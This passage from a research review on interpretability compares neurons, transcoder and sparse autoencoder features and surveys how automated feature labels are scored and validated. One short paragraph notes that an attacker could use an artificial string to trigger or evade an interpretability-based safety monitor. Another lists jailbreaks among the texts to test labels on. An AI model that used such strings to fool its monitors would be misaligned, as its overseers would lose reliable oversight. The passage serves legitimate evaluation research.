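Many of the features that do recur may be copies of the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski investigated this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), using 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Their study, like Shone and Dunlap's work, comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

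A transcoder imitates an MLP layer, so its features can match that layer's neurons in both input and output. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, g and u, but when its gate is open its activation is roughly (g·x)(u·x), which equals

¼[((u + g)·x)² − ((u − g)·x)²]

A strong positive activation requires an input aligned with u + g, and a strong negative one requires an input along the line of u − g. Each pole of a neuron therefore has one input direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder direction closely matches a pole's input direction and its column closely matches the same neuron's output vector.

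In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, neuron features made up 6% of the dictionary but accounted for 58% of all feature activations. In the largest model, they made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Their counts imply roughly the following rates of recurrence:

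| Dictionary size | Features that recur | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 94% | 5% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

Making the dictionary 32 times as large only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features, to a total close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

The non-neuron features may depend on the seed because training hardly changed some of them. In TopK transcoders, their encoder directions still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with close to zero for neuron features.

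When the researchers started the encoder directions at neurons, 92% of them ended up fairly close to a neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Both versions reached the same loss, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer one of these two very different lists over the other. The evidence for neurons comes from the runs with random starts, where some directions ended up close to neurons anyway.

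A transcoder should also respond to small changes in its input the way the real layer does. On a measure of this where 1 is perfect, the full transcoder for the Gemma layer scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while the other features scored about 0.05. This suggests that most of the non-neuron features in this transcoder don't describe how the layer computes, even if people can name them.

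The pattern has exceptions. In the largest dictionary, slightly more than half of the recurring features weren't neuron features. Transcoders that learn a separate activation threshold for each feature also had many stable non-neuron features, which Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't analyse. Neurons also leave out some categories that a person might want. In a search for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in its strongest example 76% of the time, while the selected neuron almost never did. For a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each had several meanings, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly.

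Neurons may even explain how dictionaries divide a curve. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight clear features for position in a line closely followed the responses of single neurons. If that holds generally, different dictionaries would tend to divide the curve in similar places because the model's neurons already divide it there.

### Weaker agreement in the residual stream

The residual stream has no neurons of this kind, so its coordinates could be arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 language models. They gave two models the same sentences and matched each coordinate in one with the most similar coordinate in the other. They then measured the correlation between the matched coordinates on sentences they had not used for the matching.

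Next, they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the matching. A rotation preserves the distances between sentences, so if only those distances mattered, the score would stay the same. It fell from 0.27 to 0.25 on average. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs of models. It also occurred when the researchers matched coordinates with brain scans of people reading, or with linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The gap between the original and rotated scores grew as models trained, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

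The best rotation that De Varda and colleagues could find scored far higher than the original axes, so they call the axes partially canonical, meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available. They also stress that an axis can recur across models without having a single meaning. Their result is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the coordinates of Pythia's residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions. The recurring axes give realists some reason to think that models converge on particular axes, but they do not provide a list of named features.

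### Two lists in one model

All the work on dictionaries assumes that if a correct list of features exists, adding up its entries gives the model's activation. Lucius Bushnaq argues in *The features a model thinks in* that this is an extra assumption, because features needn't add up to the activation even if each one is a single number that the model reads along one direction.

In one example, a model represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. An elephant is a point with a particular value for each attribute. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal could trigger someone's allergies. The model uses both the animals and the attributes, so a list of its features should include all 1,050.

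But the elephant direction gives the whole activation, and so do the 50 attributes together, so adding them up gives twice the activation. A researcher could halve every value to correct the total, but these would no longer be the values the circuits use. A circuit that uses only "elephant" would seem to depend half on "elephant" and half on the 50 attributes.

One commenter objects that the attributes are the real units in this model, because "elephant" is just a bundle of them, as "red triangle" is a bundle of a colour and a shape. The model couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both had the same attributes. Bushnaq accepts that an animal is nothing more than its attributes here, but replies that some bundles are special because circuits take them as input. Without the name "elephant", a simple circuit that stores a fact about elephants would seem to have 50 separate inputs.

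I think the theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't resolve this.

If only one animal appears at a time, the theorem favours the list of animals, the sparsest description, which needs one entry per state instead of up to 50. But that list leaves out the quantities that the allergy circuit uses. Bushnaq's model is hypothetical, and he says it is a guess that real models work this way. He suggests finding the circuits first, then inferring the features from the directions they read and write.

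### Whether features can be counted

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends holism, the theory that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. In a language model, these relations are distances between word vectors. Two models represent a word's meaning similarly to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the models give it completely different coordinates.

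SAE features suggest a rival view, in which "king" gets its meaning from ingredients such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild activations from features doesn't make the features ingredients of meaning. If you printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns, you could reuse some columns to rebuild several words, but the columns wouldn't mean anything. Real features also don't look like basic ingredients. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, one feature for "grow" supplied most of the meaning, and the others added details such as the "-ing" ending.

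Grindrod prefers to treat features as extra items in the network of related words. This requires features to be countable, and it isn't obvious that they are. Between any two directions there is always a third, so if every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many. No feature would then have a nearest neighbour, so comparing neighbours wouldn't work.

He answers that most directions in between have no meaning. We shouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. He allows that some meanings, such as "tall", seem continuous.

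This answer relies on intuitions about human meanings, but a model might use states that mean nothing to us. The weekday experiments support him, since the model seemed to make little use of the states between days. The features for characters in a line fit his view less well, because they overlap all along the curve. He could count the whole curve as one feature, but then the number of features depends on what counts as one. Even a countable set needn't have only one correct list, just as a country can be divided into counties or postal districts.

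### Maps at different scales

A realist about features needn't expect every method to return the same list. A national map leaves out streams that a hiking map shows, and a geological map of the same area has different entries from both, yet all three can be accurate. But accurate lists can't contradict each other, just as accurate maps can't put the same river in two different places.

For features, this means a researcher should be able to translate between lists without contradictions. The Base64 example meets this standard, because text that activates any of the three narrow features is still Base64 text. Absorption does not, because "lion" starts with L according to one list but not the other. Two dictionaries that divide a curve in different places meet the standard if a researcher can convert positions from one to the other.

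Paulo and Belrose's method can't detect most translations of this kind, because it pairs each feature with exactly one other. If one SAE has a feature for colours and another has separate features for red, green and blue, the method can match the colour feature to at most one of the three. The 30% and 42% figures could therefore understate how much the SAEs agree.

But a translation has to be short to count as agreement, because with enough directions to combine, a researcher can rebuild any direction, including a random one. The meta-SAE's translation was short, at about four parts per column, but it left 45% of the variance unexplained. Agreement also has to exceed what similar training data alone would produce, which is why Peng and colleagues compared their dictionaries with principal component analysis, and why controls with random networks matter.

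How much agreement is enough depends on what the list is for. Many researchers studying a common feature check whether it recurs across several seeds and sizes. Enumerative safety needs much more agreement, because it relies on what the list doesn't contain. If a dangerous concept had its own feature in only 30% of SAEs, independently, a single SAE would miss it 70% of the time and nine would all miss it about 4% of the time. The real odds could be worse, since Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features unique to one SAE fell only slowly as they added more SAEs, and their best fit suggests that it never reaches zero.

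## How a name is tested against the model

A feature can appear in every dictionary a researcher trains and still have the wrong label. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat whether a feature recurs and what it means as separate questions, and they treat its description as a hypothesis about its behaviour. To test the description, a researcher uses it to predict something about the feature and compares the prediction with what the model does. The same tests work for neurons and SAE features, and many build on the project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023.

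### Explaining and simulating

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the model under study was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The project introduced the test that Cunningham and colleagues later used on SAE features. GPT-4 explained each neuron from passages that activated it, and a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, used the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses s and the real activations a:

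score = average of (s − s̄)(a − ā) / (σ_s × σ_a)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages and σ_s and σ_a the standard deviations. The score is 1 for perfect guesses and about 0 for guesses unrelated to the neuron. It measures only how closely the guesses rise and fall with the true values, so a simulator whose guesses are all half the true values also scores 1.

*Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes how Bills and colleagues chose the passages. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly, which worked better than showing it random ones. For scoring, they used either random passages or a mixture of top and random ones. Most neurons fire so rarely that a random sample may contain hardly any firings, so including top passages ensures that there are some.

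This choice can change the score a lot. Take the constructed Titanic unit, which has 100 strong firings and 900 weak ones in a million tokens. Suppose the simulator guesses 1 for every token that fits the label and 0 for every other token. The correlations are roughly:

| Label | All million tokens | Strongest 100 firings and 100 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "The Titanic" | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| "Ships and voyages" | 0.23 | 0.95 |

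The broad label scores as well as the narrow one on the mixture because a sample of 100 random tokens will rarely include any tokens about ships, most of which don't make the unit fire.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

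If fixing the neuron at its average changes the predictions by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. Errors lower this score more when they have a larger effect on the output. Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard, but it requires a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

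### From 1.7% to 70%

Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's project summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% figure uses a lower threshold, requiring the explanation to account for more than half of the variance in the activations. Variance explained is the square of the correlation, so this threshold is a correlation of about 0.71.

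To reach this threshold, a neuron had to behave in a way that a short explanation could describe, GPT-4 had to find that explanation, and GPT-4 then had to use it to predict the neuron's activations accurately. A failure at any step lowers the score in the same way. GPT-4 was probably responsible for some of the failures. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores rose when it thought of counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Atkinson and Feucht add that GPT-4 was also worse than humans at predicting activations.

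In the 2026 audit that Hindustan Times reported, Cammarata asked instead how many main meanings each neuron has. About 350 of his 500 neurons had just one, but only eight or nine of the 500 would likely pass the 2023 standard.

The two standards measure different things, so a neuron can pass either one without passing the other. A neuron with one obvious subject counts towards the 70% even if nobody can predict how strongly it will fire, but it fails the 2023 test if GPT-4 missed the subject or predicted the strengths wrongly. A neuron that responds to both the Titanic and tax law could pass the 2023 test with the explanation "the Titanic or tax law", but it wouldn't count towards the 70% because it has two main meanings. The difference between 1.7% and 70% therefore doesn't measure how much the tools have improved. Somebody could measure that by scoring the new descriptions of those 500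 neurons with the 2023 method.

One result from 2023 suggests that GPT-4 wasn't the only reason neurons scored poorly. Bills and colleagues started with random directions, had GPT-4 explain them, adjusted each direction to correlate better with the simulated activations, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718 on the mixture of passages, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The same explainer and simulator could therefore do well on some units. But the procedure searched for directions that fit GPT-4's explanations, so the high scores don't show that GPT-2 XL uses those directions.

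### Four ways to use a label

Simulation is slow because the judge must produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five cheaper ways to score explanations. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the lower prices, a researcher can test every feature in a dictionary instead of a few attractive examples.

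The main tests differ in what the judge has to do with the label, and therefore in the mistakes they catch:

| Test | The judge's task | Mistake it catches | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predict which passages make the unit fire | The wrong subject | A vague label, if the other passages are random |
| Simulation | Predict the activation on each token | The wrong tokens or strengths | Anything that happens outside the sample |
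| Input synthesis | Write text that should make the unit fire | A label that is too broad, or that describes a coincidence in the sample | A label that is too narrow |
| Output prediction | Predict how changing the unit changes the model's text | A label that covers the cause of firing but not its effect | A wrong account of when the unit fires |

Tigges and colleagues used the first three on neurons. Input synthesis needs one of the others alongside it. Suppose a unit fires on all ships but has the label "the Titanic". Every text that the judge writes about the Titanic will activate the unit, so the label gets a perfect score. Detection would expose the mistake if the passages included some about other ships.

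Input synthesis can catch a wrong name that fits a sample by coincidence and passes the other tests. Suppose a unit fires on passages about the Titanic, and all such passages in the sample happen to be film reviews. The name "film reviews" may then predict quite well when the unit fires in that sample, but the unit doesn't fire when the judge writes reviews of other films.

Atkinson and Feucht describe two methods of this kind. Summarize and Score (SASC) has a language model write texts that fit a description, and measures how many standard deviations higher the unit's average activation is on these texts than on unrelated ones. MAIA does something similar for vision models. For each of three rival explanations of a unit, GPT-4 writes 14 image prompts, half of which should activate the unit if the explanation is right. Another copy of GPT-4 then uses each explanation to pick, from all 42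 prompts, the seven most likely to activate the unit and the seven least likely. Because the prompts come from all three explanations, an explanation can't do well just by suiting the prompts that GPT-4 wrote for it.

Another test of SASC used artificial units whose correct descriptions were already known. SASC found the correct description 88% of the time, and about 67% when its texts were restricted or a lot of noise was added. The correct descriptions of real units are unknown, so checks like this are one of the few ways to measure how often a labelling method is right. The 88% may be too high, however, because SASC drew its example texts from the same dataset as the descriptions.

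Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what it contributes to the text, and output prediction tests the second kind. A list of the subjects that activate the "John" neuron in Llama might pass detection, but it wouldn't help predict the neuron's effect. The 2023 explanations covered only what activates a neuron. Testing a description of a unit's effect requires changing its activation, and a change that the model would never produce by itself can have effects that the unit doesn't normally have.

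### Labels based on the strongest firings

The 20 passages that GPT-4 read in 2023 were the top 0.04% of the 50,000, so an explanation based on them may describe only the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods that write an explanation in a single pass work poorly on neurons that respond to several concepts. They use several AI agents working together instead.

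Researchers tested the labels of the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL's neurons that GPT-4 judged best explained, and found that even these labels were unreliable. Only 64% of the texts that a label picked out activated its neuron, and the label missed half of the texts that activated it. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concepts in the model's computation.

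Showing the explainer weaker activations helps only if the label can express differences in strength. For the constructed unit, the label could be "the Titanic, and weakly other ships", or it could give each subject a weight. A judge could then predict strong activations for the Titanic and weak ones for other ships, whereas with a single noun it would have to predict the same strength for both.

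Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations have less effect on the model, which makes this problem less serious for their purposes. But it remains serious for someone who uses the label as an alarm, since a unit for harmful requests might activate only weakly on an unusual one.

### Similar texts that a feature misses

Most labels come from texts on which a unit fired, and those texts don't show where it doesn't fire. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how consistently features fire on similar texts, without using labels. For each SAE feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activated it: the ten strongest and five others sampled with a preference for stronger activation. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activated it to any degree.

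If a text fits a feature's label but doesn't activate the feature, the label may be too broad or the feature may be unreliable. This test leaves out the label and uses new texts that resemble the feature's examples, so a low score points to a problem with the feature. Tian and colleagues had tried adding automatically generated descriptions to the instructions, but the new texts then activated the features less often. They think this happened because some descriptions were too general.

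One study examined a dictionary of about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they fired on no more than half of the ten similar texts used to test each feature. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Ten texts is a small sample, but chance can explain only a few of these cases. If every feature fired on 90% of similar texts, we would expect only about two of the 1,347 to score 0.5 or less.

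Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The 82 features with poor sensitivity are about 6% of those with good interpretability scores, so most did well. Still, a researcher can't tell from the examples which features are in that 6%.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of about 1 million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of smaller dictionary. Feature absorption, which stops a general feature from firing when a more specific one does, would produce this trend, but the study doesn't show how much of the trend it explains.

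These averages describe only the features that could be tested. Tian and colleagues excluded features that had too few examples or that often stopped firing when their examples were shortened. This removed 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the larger ones. The test therefore omits most rare features and many that depend on a long context, and these might matter more for safety than common ones.

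Annotators checked the generated texts by comparing them with the features' original examples. They saw texts that had failed to activate a feature with a good interpretability score, mixed with control texts, and didn't know which was which. They rated 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature. They rated only one failed text unrelated. At least one annotator was also an author, but hiding the source of each text reduces the risk of bias.

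### One label for many units

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify a unit. If "geography" fits only one neuron in a thousand, it fits about 440 of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, and no judge could use it to tell those neurons apart.

McCann (2026) has a test for this problem, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call a test of descriptive collision. It checks whether an explanation also fits unrelated features. Lamsiyah and colleagues would want strong evidence to show that a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones and holds up against "hard negatives", texts that closely resemble the right ones but shouldn't activate the feature. For a neuron labelled "Colorado", these might be passages about Utah or skiing in Switzerland. By this standard, the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report against random text is moderate evidence.

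Two neurons can correctly share a label if they perform the same function in different layers, but a label may also fit both because it is too vague. To find out which is the case, a researcher can look for texts on which one neuron fires and the other doesn't. If such texts are common and the label doesn't predict which neuron will fire, the label is incomplete.

Researchers can also look for inputs that a label gets wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026) for these adversarial inputs. Some fit the label but don't activate the unit, and others activate the unit without fitting the label. Ordinary samples may contain few inputs of either kind, so a label can score well on those samples despite these errors.

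A label that fails a test can often be corrected, as when GPT-4 revised its explanations after testing its own counterexamples. It is harder to decide how much a very artificial counterexample should count. A string of random characters that activates the Titanic unit hardly matters to a researcher studying how the model writes about ships, but it matters a lot if the unit is part of a safety monitor, because an attacker could use the string to trigger or evade the monitor.

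### A different collection of texts

Every test that uses real passages depends on where they come from. Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a neuron's label can change with the text corpus. For example, a neuron might respond equally strongly to the Titanic and to tax law. In a collection of film reviews, 99 of every 100 passages that activate it might concern the Titanic. A researcher who reads 20 of the activating passages at random would then have an 82% chance of seeing nothing about tax law. In a collection of court decisions, the proportions could be reversed, and another researcher would probably call the same neuron a tax neuron.

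Testing the label on new passages from the same collection wouldn't reveal the mistake, because "The Titanic" would still predict 99% of the firings in film reviews. The researcher would need passages from a different source.

testingthewaters, who raised this concern about Goodfire's work on neurons, lists several kinds of text on which the descriptions should also be tested:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
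- gibberish, and rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that training has given special weight
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

The post also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell you more than reading the prompt would. A neuron labelled "French text" that fires on French text doesn't meet this standard by itself, because anyone can see that the prompt is in French. The "John" neuron does somewhat better, since its label helps you predict a word that may not have appeared yet.

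The post offers an argument and no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on such texts.

### When a language model is the judge

In most of these tests, one language model writes the label and a second model, or a copy of the first, uses it. Models with similar training may miss the same things. How much this matters depends on what determines the score.

In detection and simulation tests, the score depends on how well predictions match the real activations. If GPT-4 describes a neuron incorrectly and a second copy of GPT-4 makes the same mistake, the predictions will still be wrong. In other tests, the score is a judge's rating. For example, Claude 3 Opus rated how well descriptions of Claude 3 Sonnet's features matched the texts that activated them. A mistake shared by the describer and the judge can produce a high rating in this kind of test.

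Even when a label is scored against real activations, the explainer and simulator may share an interpretation of its words that people don't. Suppose the explainer writes "formal language" and the simulator correctly takes this to mean legal boilerplate. The label gets a high score, but a person who reads it will expect the unit to fire on academic papers too. Bills and colleagues were concerned about a more extreme version, in which explanations predict activations through a hidden code, but they found that people also preferred the higher-scoring explanations. Atkinson and Feucht still complain that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague.

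If the same model writes a label and the texts used to test it, it may overlook the same cases both times, including the one that would refute the label. For example, a judge given only the label "pr" would probably not write test texts in Base64 or Bengali.

Judges also give low scores to some interpretable features. Tian and colleagues inspected features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores and found that most looked interpretable. They attributed the low scores to noise in the automatic test. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no good name.

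Comparisons of model-written and human-written labels have had mixed results. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's in 2023, while EleutherAI found model-written explanations of SAE features similar to human ones. SASC's descriptions scored higher than human descriptions, but SASC used its own measure and GPT-3 generated the test texts, so the higher score may partly reflect how well GPT-3 works with descriptions written by a language model.

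### Testing people's understanding

Using people as judges avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on their task. Marks and colleagues asked raters how interpretable a unit seemed, which measures an impression, whereas a forced-choice test measures performance. In the standard version for vision models, a participant sees images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images also activates it strongly. Guessing should give the right answer 50% of the time.

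In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this design. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could often eliminate the wrong answer because it resembled the weakly activating images.

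The flaw was large enough to reverse a published result. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 more interpretable than ViT-B/32 because 83% of answers were correct for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues calculated that ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its actual baseline, while ViT-B/32 was 27 points above. Tests that ask a language model to pick the right unit or passage from a few options could have the same problem.

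Their own design has no wrong answers to eliminate. Participants see images that activate a feature, with heatmaps of where it fires, and then click on the place in a new image where they expect it to fire. The score compares the activation at that place with the rest of the image. Let p be the percentage of the image with a lower activation than the clicked point, and m the same percentage for the image's average activation. The score is

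- 0.5 × p/m, if p is below m
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(100 − m), otherwise

If m is 70, a click with p = 85 scores 0.75 and a click with p = 35 scores 0.25. A click at the average activation always scores 0.5, whether the feature fires on a small spot or half the image, so scores are easier to compare across features.

In a second task, participants described a feature in their own words. The researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were, and how well each description matched the parts of the images where the feature fired most strongly. They measured the match with CLIP, a model that compares text with images, so this part of the human test still relied on a model. CLIP was also one of the six models they were studying. They repeated the measurement with six alternatives to CLIP and got similar results, which makes bias from using CLIP a less likely explanation for the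 scores.

The study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Its features came from SAEs for vision models, so its scores are not direct evidence about language models, but the clicking task would be easy to adapt to text. A reader could study a unit's examples, or only its label, and then mark the words in a new passage that should make the unit fire.

Participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions from 1 to 5. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, averaging 3.68, but those features had the lowest clicking score of the six models and the least agreement between descriptions. A feature can therefore seem clear to people who can't predict where it will fire, which is a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on raters' impressions of interpretability.

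## How to compare rival sets of features fairly

A researcher can run any of these tests on many units and average the scores to compare neurons, SAE features and curves on one scale. But researchers usually design a test for one kind of unit, so another kind may score badly even if people can understand it just as well.

### One weekday unit, two results

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and a unit's activation for each day is the cosine of the angle between that day and Monday. This unit is invented, but real models do arrange the days of the week in a circle.

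| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

A researcher who expects categories might label the unit "Monday" and count it as firing when its activation is above 0.5. It then fires on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. If all days are equally common, the label's specificity is one third and the unit looks polysemantic. With a threshold of 0.7, it fires only on Monday, so the specificity rises to 100% even though the unit hasn't changed.

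Another researcher might label it "closeness to Monday in the week" and ask a judge to predict the size of the activation. If "closeness" means the cosine, the label is exact. A judge who counts the days from Monday gets a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. A judge given only the label "Monday", who guesses one value for Monday and another for the other six days, gets 0.58.

Scoring a label by how well it predicts activation strength can be unfair to categorical features. If a neuron detects whether text is inside quotation marks, differences in its activation strength may mean nothing, and an accurate label would still get a mediocre score. A fair comparison therefore needs to test predictions of both whether a unit activates and how strongly, and the explainer must be free to describe the unit as either a category or a quantity.

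### Models that have learned nothing

A score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how units from an untrained model would score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training.

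They also included a control that should fail, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the highlighted tokens in a set of passages fitted each label. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider for the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

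This is probably because a random network still represents the same token similarly each time. If "Titanic" always produces roughly the same vector, an SAE can give it a feature, and "the word 'Titanic'" is an accurate label, though it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues measured how far a feature depends on single tokens by the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

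where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the feature's total activation that fall on each token. A feature for one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and a feature spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and the features didn't become more complex in later layers.

Heap and colleagues argue that an average naming score doesn't show that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, though they don't rule it out. They also accept that an SAE could be describing a random network correctly, since such a network passes on some structure from its input. That is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but it doesn't justify using the score to argue that one set of units captures more of what a model has learned. For that, the score needs to fall when the model has learned nothing. Neurons need the same control,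 because a neuron in a random network may also respond mostly to a few tokens.

### Dictionaries that have learned little

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. They fixed either the encoder or the dictionary's columns at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the columns could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

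They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several tests. For probing, a classifier has to recognise a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, and guessing scores 0.5. For editing, they transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 features active per token:

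| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Columns kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Columns fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A judge using the labels to predict which texts activated a feature was right 88% of the time when the columns stayed near random and 90% of the time when training was unrestricted.

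Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline figures for probing and editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline in their table matches the fully trained SAE on every measure. Across their repeated runs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

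Training can also change a "near random" column substantially. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction r can be 0.8r + 0.6v, where v is any direction at right angles to r. It can therefore have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned in training, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to r to 0.95, which caps the similarity with v at 0.31, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

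Fixing the columns also leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines which texts activate a feature, so it isn't surprising that labels based on those texts remain accurate. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time.

The experiment shows that good scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary's directions, but it doesn't show that training an SAE achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a critique of evaluation, not a rejection of SAEs.

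Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that randomising the model tests whether an interpretability score depends on what the model learned, while randomising the SAE tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Neurons involve no second training run, so their nearest equivalent to a randomised SAE is a set of random directions, which Goodfire used as a baseline.

### A measurement with a stated error

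The choice of texts can also decide a comparison. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, a preprint from November, proposes a way to state that choice and measure how much depends on it. The method starts from a named concept, such as a "for" loop in the programming language Python, and measures how strongly each neuron responds to it. It uses three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the concept, here real "for" loops.
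- Set B contains the same token in another role, such as the word "for" in a comment.
- Set C contains ordinary code.

In simplified form, a neuron's entry in the profile is

(average activation on A − average activation on B) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation on set C, at the same kind of position in the text. If a neuron averages 1.1 on A and 0.7 on B and has a σ of 0.2, its entry is 2. One that averages 11 and 7 with a σ of 4 gets an entry of 1. Its raw response is ten times as large but less unusual for that neuron.

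A program generates the prompts. It draws the variable names, the nesting and the surrounding statements at the rates found in about 253,000 real Python files, and logs every draw. Wilam generates the whole collection twice. The difference between the two resulting profiles serves as a unit of noise:

d = √(2(1 − cosine similarity of the two profiles))

For OpenCoder-1.5B, a small open model for code, the median similarity was 0.986, so d was about 0.17. The difference between two concepts is then measured as a multiple of this noise.

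Nine checks come before interpreting any profile, and two of them can rule the method out for a model. One shuffles the labels of A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set. Both should give almost no profile. The real profiles were typically more than ten times as large as the 95th percentile of these null results. Wilam also ran the prompts on an untrained version of the model as a baseline, and the similarity between the two draws was only about 0.71.

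Of the 5% of neurons that respond most to "for" as a loop, only about 25% were also among the 5% that respond most to "for" inside a list comprehension, a more compact way of writing a loop. The overlap expected by chance is 5%, and the overlap between two samples for the same kind of loop was 87%. At the end of pretraining, removing a concept's neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing the same number of random neurons, measured where Python's grammar determines the next token.

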